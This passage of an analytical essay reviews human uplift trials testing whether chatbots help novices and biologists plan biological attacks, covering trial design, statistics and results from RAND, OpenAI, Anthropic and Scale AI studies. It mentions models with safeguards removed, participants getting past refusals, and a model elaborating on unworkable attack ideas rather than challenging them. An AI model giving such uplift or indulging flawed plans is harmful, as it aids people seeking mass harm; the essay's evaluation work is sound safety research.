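The participants also differ from the people who cause concern. Most spent a few minutes on a problem a researcher had given them. A determined person could spend weeks learning to use a chatbot well and could check its answers by searching. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, people who had both tools switched from the chatbot to web search mostly to verify its answers. In most of the comparisons above, people had only one of the two tools.

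Newer models may be better than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o at drawing out missing details, which would weaken the medical result in particular. But Allu and Kagan tried three models, from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.4, and found that the choice made no significant difference, because the problem was what people asked for. On hazardous subjects, a chatbot may also refuse to answer.

A conversation has its clearest advantage over a list of links in troubleshooting, yet none of these experiments followed people through a project in which they made mistakes and asked for help with them. Zhang and colleagues tested novices on longer biology problems, but on a computer, where a mistake does not ruin a week of lab work.

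## How a fair comparison is made

Anyone who runs an uplift trial has to decide what the comparison group may use, who takes part, how long they get and what counts as success. Each choice can raise or lower the measured uplift, and the two sides disagree partly because they rely on trials that differ in these choices.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running randomised controlled trials (RCTs), in which chance decides who gets the chatbot. The interviews covered 16 studies, three of which will probably stay unpublished for commercial or security reasons. The public evidence is therefore incomplete, and outsiders can't tell which way the missing studies would shift it.

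### What the control arm may use

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research group Active Site, tightly controlled the comparison group in their eight-week laboratory trial. Firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Control participants could use search engines, videos, scientific papers and online textbooks. They could read forums but not post on them, and could not email or message anyone for help. The rules also forbade participants from studying the tasks at home.

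A trial that lets control participants read AI summaries understates what AI adds. But people who search today often see such summaries, so a trial that blocks the summaries probably overstates how much these people would gain by also using a chatbot. Such a trial measures what AI adds to the internet of a few years ago, which is useful as long as the result isn't presented as a comparison with present-day search. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that people also use AI to write web pages, so even with a strict firewall, control participants may read a chatbot's work without knowing it.

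Barring participants from asking other people for help probably raises the measured uplift. Without forums and email, only the chatbot can answer their questions, so the uplift includes help that someone on a forum might have given. A trial could instead allow both groups every realistic tool, including forums and email, and give only one group the chatbot. This would be closer to real life, but people on forums might reply with answers from a chatbot, so the other group could also get chatbot help.

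Control participants can also cheat by using AI, which shrinks the gap between the arms. An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues contrasted these studies with drug trials, where control patients probably can't get the drug. Researchers can lock down the laptops, monitor what people use, or offer an amnesty at the end so that people who broke the rules admit it. In Hong and colleagues' exit survey, four of the 76 control participants reported occasional use of AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

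Pay also affects cheating. Zhang and colleagues paid their participants by the hour and argue that those on the written tasks, who mostly got no bonus for good answers, had little reason to cheat. But they also had less reason to try hard, and a real attacker presumably would try hard. A bonus would make participants more like real attackers but would tempt the control group to use a chatbot.

### Which year's tools form the baseline

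A control arm is part of a single study, whereas Paskov and colleagues use "baseline" to mean a reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. Choosing a baseline is difficult because there was always some earlier tool. For example, one interviewee pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants.

Suppose 5% of people with search succeed at a task, and 10% of people with a chatbot do. Four years later, search includes AI answers, and the figures are 20% and 25%. Trials in both years would find an uplift of 5 percentage points. Measured against the first year's search, however, the uplift has grown from 5 points to 20. An interviewee called the failure to notice this kind of increase the "boiling frog" problem.

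Developers' rules can leave the baseline undefined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that sets its threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". If those tools include rival chatbots, each new model may again seem to add little to the last. People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested standard sets of control tools for common settings, which would at least make trials comparable.

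The chatbot can also change during a trial. One interviewee noticed the same model refusing more requests after an update. Hong and colleagues gave participants each new model as it came out, so GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. The result reflects a mixture of models and probably understates what the newest one could have done if it had been available throughout.

### People, time and training

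Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they recruit students and professionals who don't want to harm anyone. A determined attacker would work harder with both the chatbot and the search engine, so it isn't clear whether using these participants makes the measured difference between the two too large or too small.

A short time limit favours whichever tool is faster. Suppose that people with search need ten days for a task and people with a chatbot need seven. A trial that stops on day eight will find a large difference in success, while one that stops on day thirty will find none. Hong and colleagues allowed 39 sessions of four hours. Zhang and colleagues allowed an hour and a half for four of their eight tests and between four and 13 hours for the others. On most of the tests, however, extra time helped the people with chatbots and did little for the people without them.

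Time limits also matter in comparisons with experts. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with LLMs beat experts on several tests, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. Some of the novices' advantage may have come from the extra time.

Poor training in using chatbots lowers the measured uplift. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a four-hour course before assigning them to groups, so both groups had the same preparation, but 40% of the participants with LLMs never uploaded a photograph to the model. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants already had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which probably raised their scores above what most novices would get.

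How much training participants should get depends on the purpose of the trial. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that people confuse how well users perform with a model now and how well they will perform after a few years of practice. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know about later performance, but a trial can only test people as they are or after a short course.

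### What counts as success, and who judges it

The simplest score is whether a person finished the task. That score is hard to dispute, but if almost nobody finishes, it misses any help the chatbot gave along the way. Counting completed steps captures that help and usually makes a chatbot look better. Hong and colleagues found more sign of benefit when they counted steps than when they counted finished workflows. But steps are only worth counting if people who get further would eventually finish, which an eight-week trial can't establish.

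*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends dividing a procedure into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. Researchers can then learn about the later stages even when most people fail early. In a real project, however, someone who fails a stage can't simply move on to the next, so success on the segments overstates success on the whole procedure.

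The choice of task can also remove the part where a chatbot would have helped. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, participants were given the scientific paper that the task was based on, so they had to interpret it but not find it. This was the only test on which the LLM group did no better, and the researchers suspect that providing the paper was the reason. A trial also tests only one route to a goal, so a chatbot that gives no uplift on that route might still help on another.

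Written answers are also hard to grade fairly, because chatbots write fluently and at length. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through fluency alone, so a grader who likes long, tidy plans may find uplift where there is none. Graders should therefore not be told which arm an answer came from, although they may guess from the style.

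Physical results are easier to judge blind. In the Active Site trial, two couriers who had no part in the scoring collected the laboratory samples, and staff intermixed samples from both groups before testing them. Participants used code names, and the researchers wrote their analysis code before they learned who had been in which group.

Participants, however, always know whether they have a chatbot. Those who have one may persist longer because they expect it to help, and those without one may give up. This distorts a measurement of the model's ability. But people outside a trial also have expectations about chatbots, so these differences in persistence may be part of the effect when the aim is to predict real use.

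### Three ways to state one result

Researchers can describe the same difference in scores with very different numbers. In what follows, p₀ is the share of people who succeed without the chatbot, and p₁ is the share who succeed with it. Statisticians borrow the word "risk" from medicine, where it means the probability of an outcome, good or bad.

- **Risk difference** = p₁ − p₀
- **Risk ratio** = p₁ ÷ p₀
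- **Odds ratio** = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A success rate of 50% means odds of 1, and a rate of 80% means odds of 4.

Zhang and colleagues report that LLM access raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. If the figures were exactly 5% and 17%, the risk difference would be 12 percentage points and the risk ratio would be 0.17 ÷ 0.05, or 3.4. The odds of a correct answer would be 0.17 ÷ 0.83 = 0.205 with the LLM and 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053 without it, so the odds ratio would be about 3.9.

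The paper's headline result, however, is that novices with LLMs were "4.16× more accurate". The main text gives this figure with a "95% odds-ratio confidence interval" of 2.63 to 6.87, so 4.16 is an odds ratio. It is slightly higher than the 3.9 calculated from the published percentages because those percentages are rounded. The ratio of the accuracies is closer to 3.5, which is still a large effect. But the abstract omits the words "odds-ratio", so a reader would naturally take 4.16 to mean that accuracy had more than quadrupled.

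Gupta and colleagues repeat the mistake in a table that lists the result as a 4.16-fold "accuracy uplift" alongside an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 from a different trial. Readers can't rank the two results from these figures, since the trials used different tasks and the figures may not be on the same scale.

Researchers have good reason to calculate odds ratios, which come directly out of logistic regression, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no outcomes. When success is rare, the odds ratio and the risk ratio are almost equal. They move apart as success becomes common, as these invented cases show:

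| Success without chatbot | Success with chatbot | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 points | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 17% | 12 points | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 points | 1.6 | 4.0 |

All three odds ratios are about 4, but with the chatbot, three more people in a thousand succeed in the top row and three more in ten in the bottom row. A large ratio can come from a small absolute change when few people succeed without help, so readers need the starting rate to judge how much the change matters.

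*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests that regulators could require a review when "uplift ratios exceed predetermined values". A rule that relies on ratios alone has problems at both high and zero control-arm success rates. If half the control arm succeeds, the risk ratio cannot exceed 2, however good the chatbot is. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio cannot be calculated. A threshold that also used the risk difference would avoid both problems.

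### When a trial finds no difference

In a trial with ten people in each arm, one person might succeed without the chatbot and four with it. The success rate is four times as high with the chatbot, but Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small numbers, gives a p-value of about 0.30. This means that if the chatbot made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so they would report no significant uplift. However, the result fits a useless chatbot and a very useful one about equally well, so it does not show that there was no uplift.

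A rough formula shows how many people a trial needs in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 0.05 level:

people per arm ≈ 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

A study needs about 103 people in each arm to detect a rise from 5% to 17%, and about 2,200 in each arm to detect a rise from 5% to 7%. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants in total.

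Trials that ask each person many questions need fewer people. Zhang and colleagues got hundreds of answers from the ten participants who took their written tests. But ten people may not be typical of novices, however many questions they answer.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter standard for new claims, a p-value below 0.005, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. By the same formula, this raises the 103 people per arm to about 175. The stricter standard makes sense for a claim that AI helps office workers, but it is harder to defend for a safety test, where missing a real danger may do much more harm than raising a false alarm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that such studies cannot rely on traditional significance at all, and that researchers should combine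 the numbers with observations of how participants worked. That would make better use of small trials, but it also leaves more room for researchers to see what they expected.

A fair comparison includes a confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the 95% interval for the risk ratio on the main outcome ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out that LLMs more than doubled success or cut it by three quarters.

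### Novices or trained people

Most trials recruit novices, and critics argue that this tests the wrong people. The argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. In a country of 100 million people, including 100,000 trained biologists, if one person in a million would attempt an attack, there would be about 100 willing novices and only about a one-in-ten chance of a willing biologist.

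The argument for testing trained people is that they are much closer to success than novices. Suppose 100 novices and an average of 0.1 biologists attempt an attack, and a chatbot raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000 and a biologist's from 1% to 3%. The expected number of extra successes is then 0.002 from each group (100 × 0.00002 for novices and 0.1 × 0.02 for biologists). These numbers are invented, and a small change to any of them would make one group matter more than the other. The calculation also assumes that biologists are as likely as anyone else to want to attack, and nobody knows whether they are.

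Past attacks give the critics some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate training working on its biological programme, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. But the cult's biological attacks failed despite this training, which is consistent with the view that knowledge is only a small part of the problem.

Critics also argue that trained people should benefit from a better model before novices do, because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. If so, a developer that waits for novices to show uplift will get the warning late. The argument seems right for help with a single difficult step, but it is less obvious for basic explanation, which a trained person doesn't need.

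Researchers test novices anyway for practical reasons. Experts are expensive, hard to recruit and differ greatly from one another. In a trial with only a few dozen experts, chance may put the best ones in the same arm. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and whose staff helped to run the Active Site trial, adds that success is harder to define for original research than for an established protocol, and that studies of dual-use research need closer oversight. It wants researchers to start piloting such studies now.

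One proposal is to use experts as their own controls. Each expert does one task with the internet only and a matched task with the internet and an LLM, and half of them do the LLM task first. The measured effect is the difference between each person's two results, averaged across everyone. Suppose a junior researcher takes ten days without the LLM and six with it, while a veteran takes four days and three. The average saving is two and a half days, and the large gap in skill between them drops out of the calculation.

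The weakness of this design is that people carry over what they learn from one task to the next. An expert who learns a method from the LLM in the first task can use it in the internet-only task that follows, which inflates the internet-only result and shrinks the measured uplift. It is also hard to match two tasks for difficulty. Zhang and colleagues used a version of this design with their ten written-test participants, who were novices rather than experts and alternated between working with and without LLMs on different questions.

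### The cost of a trial, and what it can miss

In February 2026 METR published five lessons from the Active Site trial, written by one of the people who ran it. The trial cost $1.9 million. METR says this is comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that researchers use to test models directly. It estimates that one benchmark cost about $0.4 million and another $2.9 million. Staffing the trial was harder than funding it, because a team of four worked on it for more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing another model on the same participants adds little cost.

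This trial also took longer than the days or few weeks that companies typically have between finishing a model and planning its release. The laboratory work alone lasted eight weeks, during which developers launched four new frontier models. METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using them to check whether quick benchmark tests predict what people can do. Benchmarks are easy to repeat on each new model, but we can infer little about human users from them until someone has made that comparison.

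METR doesn't know whether trials like this one overstate or understate real effects, but it mainly worries that they understate them. Participants may be slow to learn how to use the models, and outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. A trial that ends after eight weeks doesn't measure either of these later gains.

The trial by Hong and colleagues may also overstate how much chatbots help. It used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers, and these filters would reduce the help that ordinary users get. The trial also provided a fully equipped laboratory, left out the work of obtaining materials, and simplified some of the tasks. These choices made success easier in both arms, and their effect on uplift depends on whether a chatbot would have helped with the missing work. Positive results also call for caution because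 repeat studies in the social sciences typically find effects less than half the size of the originals, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good filters take months to develop. Its plan for twice-yearly trials depends on having safeguards in place early, because a model may be in use for half a year before anyone measures how much it helps novices. If the result is bad, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but not on one whose weights people have already downloaded.

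## Trials of finding and planning on paper

In the cheapest uplift trials, participants only answer questions or draft a plan, and experts grade what they write. This format suits a comparison with search because both tools can help people find and combine information. However, nobody follows the instructions afterwards, so a high grade means only that a grader expected them to work.

### Two trials with the models of 2023

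*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, published by RAND in January 2024, describes an early trial of this kind. The organisers put 36 researchers into 12 teams of three, and aimed to give each team a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone used to LLMs. They asked each team to plan a biological attack on paper in seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

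The teams worked on four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot that RAND calls LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND doesn't name the models, which dated from the summer of 2023.

Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, marked the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) and discussed their disagreements before settling on final marks. Mouton and colleagues then combined the biology and security marks with a geometric mean:

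viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

Viability is the square root of the product of the operations and biology scores, which penalises a plan that is strong on only one of them. For example, one team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its viability was √5.625, or 2.37. An ordinary average would have given it 2.88.

Plans from teams with only the internet scored 3.52 on average, compared with 3.64 for teams with LLM A and 2.96 for teams with LLM B. Neither difference from the internet-only teams was statistically significant. No plan reached 7, where RAND's "satisfactory" range begins.

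Mouton and colleagues concluded that the LLMs of that summer could not help with planning a biological attack, but their data support a weaker claim. They estimated that the trial could detect a change of about one point, so it would probably have missed a smaller benefit. Differences between teams also obscured any effect of the chatbots. The four internet-only teams differed by up to 1.33 points, while teams with a chatbot scored only 0.22 points lower than them on average. Mouton and colleagues say that their results could not rule out a risk.

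The chat logs suggest why the chatbots made so little difference. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search. LLM B answered more readily, but it gave useful material in small pieces, and its users had to check its answers. Members of one LLM B team said they had been getting the information they needed, but their plan received the lowest mark of the 12, so people's impressions of how much a chatbot helped them are evidently a poor guide to the quality of their plans.

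RAND also added three teams with unusual backgrounds, all of which had a chatbot. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team knew LLMs very well but had no biological or operational experience, and its plan received the highest score, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed the biological part of that success to careful reading of the scientific literature rather than to the chatbot. Fewer experts marked this plan, and it did not go through the discussion round, which had lowered the other plans' marks by more than half a point on average. Still, the result gives the sceptics some support, since a team without biologists apparently got further by reading published papers than others did by questioning a model.

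OpenAI published its own trial in the same month, in which participants worked alone for hours instead of in teams for weeks. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had each taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had internet access, and a randomly chosen half of each group also had GPT-4. Each participant did five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. The graders did not know who had used the model.

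With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Completeness, meaning how much of the necessary detail an answer contained, rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. GPT-4 did not save either group time, and each task took about 20 to 30 minutes.

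The experts seem to have gained more than the students, but they used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students used the ordinary version. The experts' larger gain could therefore come from their training, the lack of refusals, or chance.

OpenAI itself raised the possibility that some of the gain in completeness may also come from chatbots' tendency to write long, detailed answers. A person reading web pages may find a detail but not bother to write it down.

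An average score also doesn't show whether the weak or the strong answers improved. If an attacker needs nearly every step to be right, a small improvement is harmless in a weak answer but could be serious in a strong one. OpenAI therefore counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but these differences were not significant either.

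OpenAI also looked at what participants had searched for, and found that papers with step-by-step protocols, even for quite dangerous agents, were easier to locate than it had expected. This supports the view that search already gives as much help as chatbots, at least for people who have studied some biology, and it left GPT-4 less room to help.

### Small trials in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Kevin Esvelt, senior author on the MIT class exercise, tested whether an LLM helped biologists predict the consequences of mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life. The participants had graduate training but were unfamiliar with the idea. Those with an LLM did slightly worse than those without one, though the difference was not significant, and false statements in the model's output caused some of the trouble. The trial was too small to settle much,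 but it suggests that a chatbot may help less with an unfamiliar danger than with a published method, because the user can't tell which parts of its output are true.

Anthropic has run a longer series of trials. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, describes one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute credited only Anthropic with a human trial, so it evidently did not count OpenAI's GPT-4 study.

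In March 2025 Anthropic reported that access to its model had helped novices somewhat, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The results for Claude Opus 4 worried the company more. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which reports its safety tests, says the company could not rule out enough uplift to require its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. The uplift ratio of 2.53 that Gupta and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4 comes from this series of trials.

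Failing to rule out uplift does not demonstrate it, and groups this small are rarely enough to show whether uplift exists. In a group of eight, one person who scores 40 points below everyone else lowers the average by five points. A company deciding whether to add safeguards can reasonably act on such evidence, because waiting may do serious harm, but the exact ratio is a less reliable guide to how much Claude helped.

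Anthropic's trials of later models also included trained biologists. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, had up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus in the laboratory. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point rubric and checked for 18 "critical failures", any one of which would ruin the procedure.

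The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. With groups this small, a difference is significant by a standard t-test only if the averages are more than one standard deviation apart. Small trials that reach significance therefore tend to overstate the true effect, because chance has often widened the measured gap.

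The comparison between models is less clear. Ten people who used Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, while ten who used its successor, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The newer model probably didn't make biologists worse at the task. The gap more likely came from chance differences between the groups or from different conditions, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the others had three. Some of the improvement from 6.6 with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview could also come from a difference in training. Anthropic says the version of Mythos Preview in the trial was trained only to be helpful, without refusals, and does not say this of Opus 4.6.

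Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable. Nobody in any group wrote a complete protocol, and the best one written with Mythos Preview still had two critical failures. Mythos Preview therefore gave no uplift if success means a protocol that works, because every protocol would have failed with or without it, but it left considerably less to fix. That reduction matters more if the writer can find someone to correct the remaining errors than if the writer works alone and doesn't know which steps are wrong.

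Anthropic also had the model write five protocols with little human help. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the protocols written by the biologists who used it. PhD-level training apparently added little to what the model could do by itself, though five protocols is a small sample.

In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea instead of challenging it. Anthropic does not describe a comparison group that used only the internet, so the trial doesn't show how much the chatbot added to search.

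Anthropic's expert red-teamers rated the same model's help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give). The median rating was 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Several experts thought the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this impression might arise because people don't notice errors outside their own field. If so, a specialist's opinion of how much a chatbot helps is least reliable on the subjects where it seems to help most.

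By June 2026 Anthropic was more worried. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still thought the model fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

### A test on which models overtook virologists

Many of these worries are based on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from the research group SecureBio. It asks about practical problems in virology, such as why an experiment went wrong, and some questions include images. In the format Zhang and colleagues used, each question comes with four to ten statements, and a person must select all the true ones and none of the false.

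This makes the test very hard to pass by luck. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024. Expert virologists average only about 22% on questions in their own specialities. They have 15 to 30 minutes for each question and can use search and any other resource except LLMs and colleagues.

Anthropic reported that Claude went from below that expert average to well above it within a year, and later reported scores of 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in 2025 that models had overtaken PhD-level scientists at troubleshooting.

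The experts could use a search engine and scored 22% on the benchmark, while the model scored 57%, so the model must be doing something that the experts could not do by looking things up in half an hour. This counts against the claim that a chatbot only repeats what a competent search would find. However, the experts might have closed some of the gap with more time, and a multiple-choice question supplies the possible answers, which someone with a real failed experiment would have to think of themselves.

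The score also measures the model's performance rather than that of a person using it. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, members of the public failed to get information that the models could evidently provide. Zhang and colleagues investigated whether novices in biology would fail in the same way.

### Novices on eight biology tests

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI and at SecureBio, ran two experiments in parallel. In the first, ten people took written tests, alternating between questions with and without LLMs. The researchers call this group "non-STEM" (from outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics), although it included a computer science student and a psychology student specialising in neuroscience, as well as graduates in English, film and communications. In the second, 47 other people with technical backgrounds and some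 programming experience did longer computing and design tasks. Most did one task each, either with or without LLMs.

Participants with LLMs could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude models, and compare their answers. They also had Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a long report. This setup is closer to what a determined person would do than a trial of a single model, but it makes it impossible to tell which model helped.

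The people with LLMs did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. The scores below come from three of those seven and from the exception:

| Test | Search only | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One coding task from a set of three | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The gaps in the first three rows are far larger than any in the 2024 trials. On the virology test, novices who could search scored slightly below 6.25%, the score expected from tossing a coin for each statement if every question had only four. They had up to an hour and a half to read anything on the public web, but this hardly helped them. They couldn't find or use what the answers required, even if much of it was online.

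With LLMs, the same novices outscored the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. They scored 27.7% against the experts' 22.2% on the virology test, and 41.3% against 31.0% on the pathogen test. The experts stayed ahead on a molecular biology test, with 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%. The experts had much less time per question, so these comparisons are better evidence of how much the novices improved than of which group would score higher under equal conditions.

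Novices who used the models often scored lower than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice the novices' score. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, it scored 60.5%, compared with the novices' 42.2%.

The novices could not know in advance which model was best, so that criticism is not quite fair to them. About half of those with LLMs were unsure what to believe when different models disagreed. On the pathogen test, the models averaged 41.1%, practically the same as the novices. Still, Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, contrary to the usual warning about over-trust. In the car-buying experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people did worse by accepting the model's answer, because the researchers had picked a question that it got wrong. Deferring helps when the model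 is right more often than the user, as it usually was on the novices' tests.

The novices clearly beat the models only on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, where they scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on open-ended problems. However, some participants found questions from this exam posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. If a few participants also saw the answers, their scores would partly reflect ordinary search, which could help explain the gap.

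The study also gives some evidence about how the LLMs helped. When asked what they found most useful, 35% of participants chose explanations of concepts, 25% chose finding information, and only 12% chose detecting errors. But when the researchers analysed the written responses, major corrections were 37 percentage points more common in those written with LLMs, while independent explanation hardly changed. This fits the argument that a conversation's clearest advantage is in troubleshooting, but the support is weak because the researchers used LLMs to classify the responses and the confidence interval for the difference in major corrections ran from about 6 to 67 points.

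Access to LLMs made people more confident, and most were overconfident with or without it. Participants who said they were 100% sure were right about 45% of the time with LLMs and 35% without. Those with search alone knew less and overestimated their knowledge by more. Being wrong more than half the time when certain would seriously hamper a person with harmful intentions in a project with many steps.

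Zhang and colleagues conclude that LLMs may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". Their results support the claim about specialized expertise more than the claim about tacit knowledge, because a written question can't measure tacit knowledge in Ouagrham-Gormley's sense. A novice who picks the right explanation for a failed experiment knows what an expert would say, which may or may not help in the lab.

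### When everyone has the key paper

The advantage did not appear on the Long-Form Virology test. Fifteen people with technical backgrounds worked for up to 13 hours on a design problem based on a published paper. Both groups received the paper at the start and had time to read it. The group without LLMs scored 58.2% and the group with them 53.4%, a difference well within what chance could produce.

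If Zhang and colleagues are right that providing the paper caused this, much of a chatbot's help on such tasks comes from finding the right source. The MIT class exercise, in which chatbots led students to detailed published protocols, also supports this conclusion.

This result is awkward for both sides. People who favour the conversational view often say that finding the pages was never the hard part, yet here the help seems to disappear once people have the right page. Sceptics face the problem that people still had to find the paper, even though it was available to anyone. If novices find the key paper with a chatbot but not with a search engine, the chatbot gives uplift even when every word of the paper is public.

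The paper may not be the whole explanation, however. When the researchers ran four models on this task without a human, two refused most or all of the prompts, so participants with LLMs may have had less help here than on the other tests. The researchers also left a required instruction out of the version they gave to people, and had to mark one part of the task on seven criteria instead of ten. With only 15 people, the trial could have missed a substantial difference.

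A better test would use four groups: search only, search with the paper, search with a chatbot, and search with both the paper and a chatbot. If their scores were, hypothetically, 20%, 55%, 50% and 57%, the chatbot would add 30 points for people without the paper but only two for people with it, so nearly all its benefit would come from finding the source. If the scores were instead 20%, 35%, 50% and 65%, the chatbot would add 30 points with or without the paper, so its benefit would come from something else. Zhang and colleagues ran only the two groups with the paper, so they can't separate the paper's effect from that of the task's other unusual features.

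The result also can't explain the gains on the other tests. There may be no single paper that explains why an experiment failed, so the reader has to combine facts from several sources and apply them to the case. Finding the source probably accounts for most of the advantage when a task follows a published method, and for less of it when the task is to work out what went wrong.

### Why the results changed after 2024

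The 2024 trials found little or no gain from chatbots, while later ones found large gains on some tasks. Better models are the obvious explanation. Rising scores on the Virology Capabilities Test support it, since the test itself didn't change, but the models took that test alone. The closest thing to a repeated human trial is Anthropic's virus protocol task, in which the average number of critical failures rose from 5.6 to 6.6 and then fell to 4.3. With groups of about ten people, even a steady improvement would be unlikely to show up clearly in these averages.

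The strength of a model's safeguards does not by itself explain how much participants gained. LLM A's refusals clearly held some of RAND's teams back, so a model that refused less might have raised their scores. But OpenAI's experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, and they gained less than one point out of ten. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study used ordinary models with safeguards in place and still gained a great deal, partly because most of them showed no sign of difficulty in getting past refusals.

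Differences between the tasks could explain more. RAND's graders marked whole plans, in which one bad assumption about biology could invalidate everything that depended on it. Zhang and colleagues mostly marked separate answers, so a participant could get one question wrong and still get the next one right. Their trial also produced hundreds of answers, while RAND's main comparison had 12 plans. Separate marking and a larger number of answers make a real gain much easier to detect, which may account for part of the change in results between 2024 and 2026.

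The measured uplift also depends on how well people do without a chatbot. OpenAI's participants found published protocols quite easily, while the novices on the virology test scored 5% with search. A chatbot has more room to improve a score of 5% than to help with a task people can already do. If OpenAI had set questions that people could rarely answer with search, GPT-4 might have shown more uplift even in 2024, or it might have failed on them too.

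The participants also differed in how much biology they knew. Most of RAND's teams had a member with some background in it, and OpenAI's students had at least taken a course, whereas the ten people who took the written tests had mostly studied other subjects. People who know less have more to gain from a tool that supplies knowledge. But RAND's least prepared teams did very badly with a chatbot, and no similar team worked without one, so nobody knows whether the chatbot helped them.

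Finally, the tools have changed. OpenAI had switched off web browsing for GPT-4 in its trial, so participants compared the model's answers from training with their own search results and then combined the two. By 2025, participants could ask Gemini Deep Research to search and read for them. Some of the later uplift may come from the tool searching more persistently than a beginner does. This could fairly be called search, though a beginner could not have done it by hand in the same time.

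The cleanest way to separate these explanations would be to repeat the five OpenAI tasks with similar people, the old scoring and a current model. If the gain were still under one point, the trials' results would differ mostly because of their tasks, but if it were several points, better models would be the main cause. Until someone does this, better models are the most likely single cause because benchmark scores have risen, but how much they contribute is a guess.

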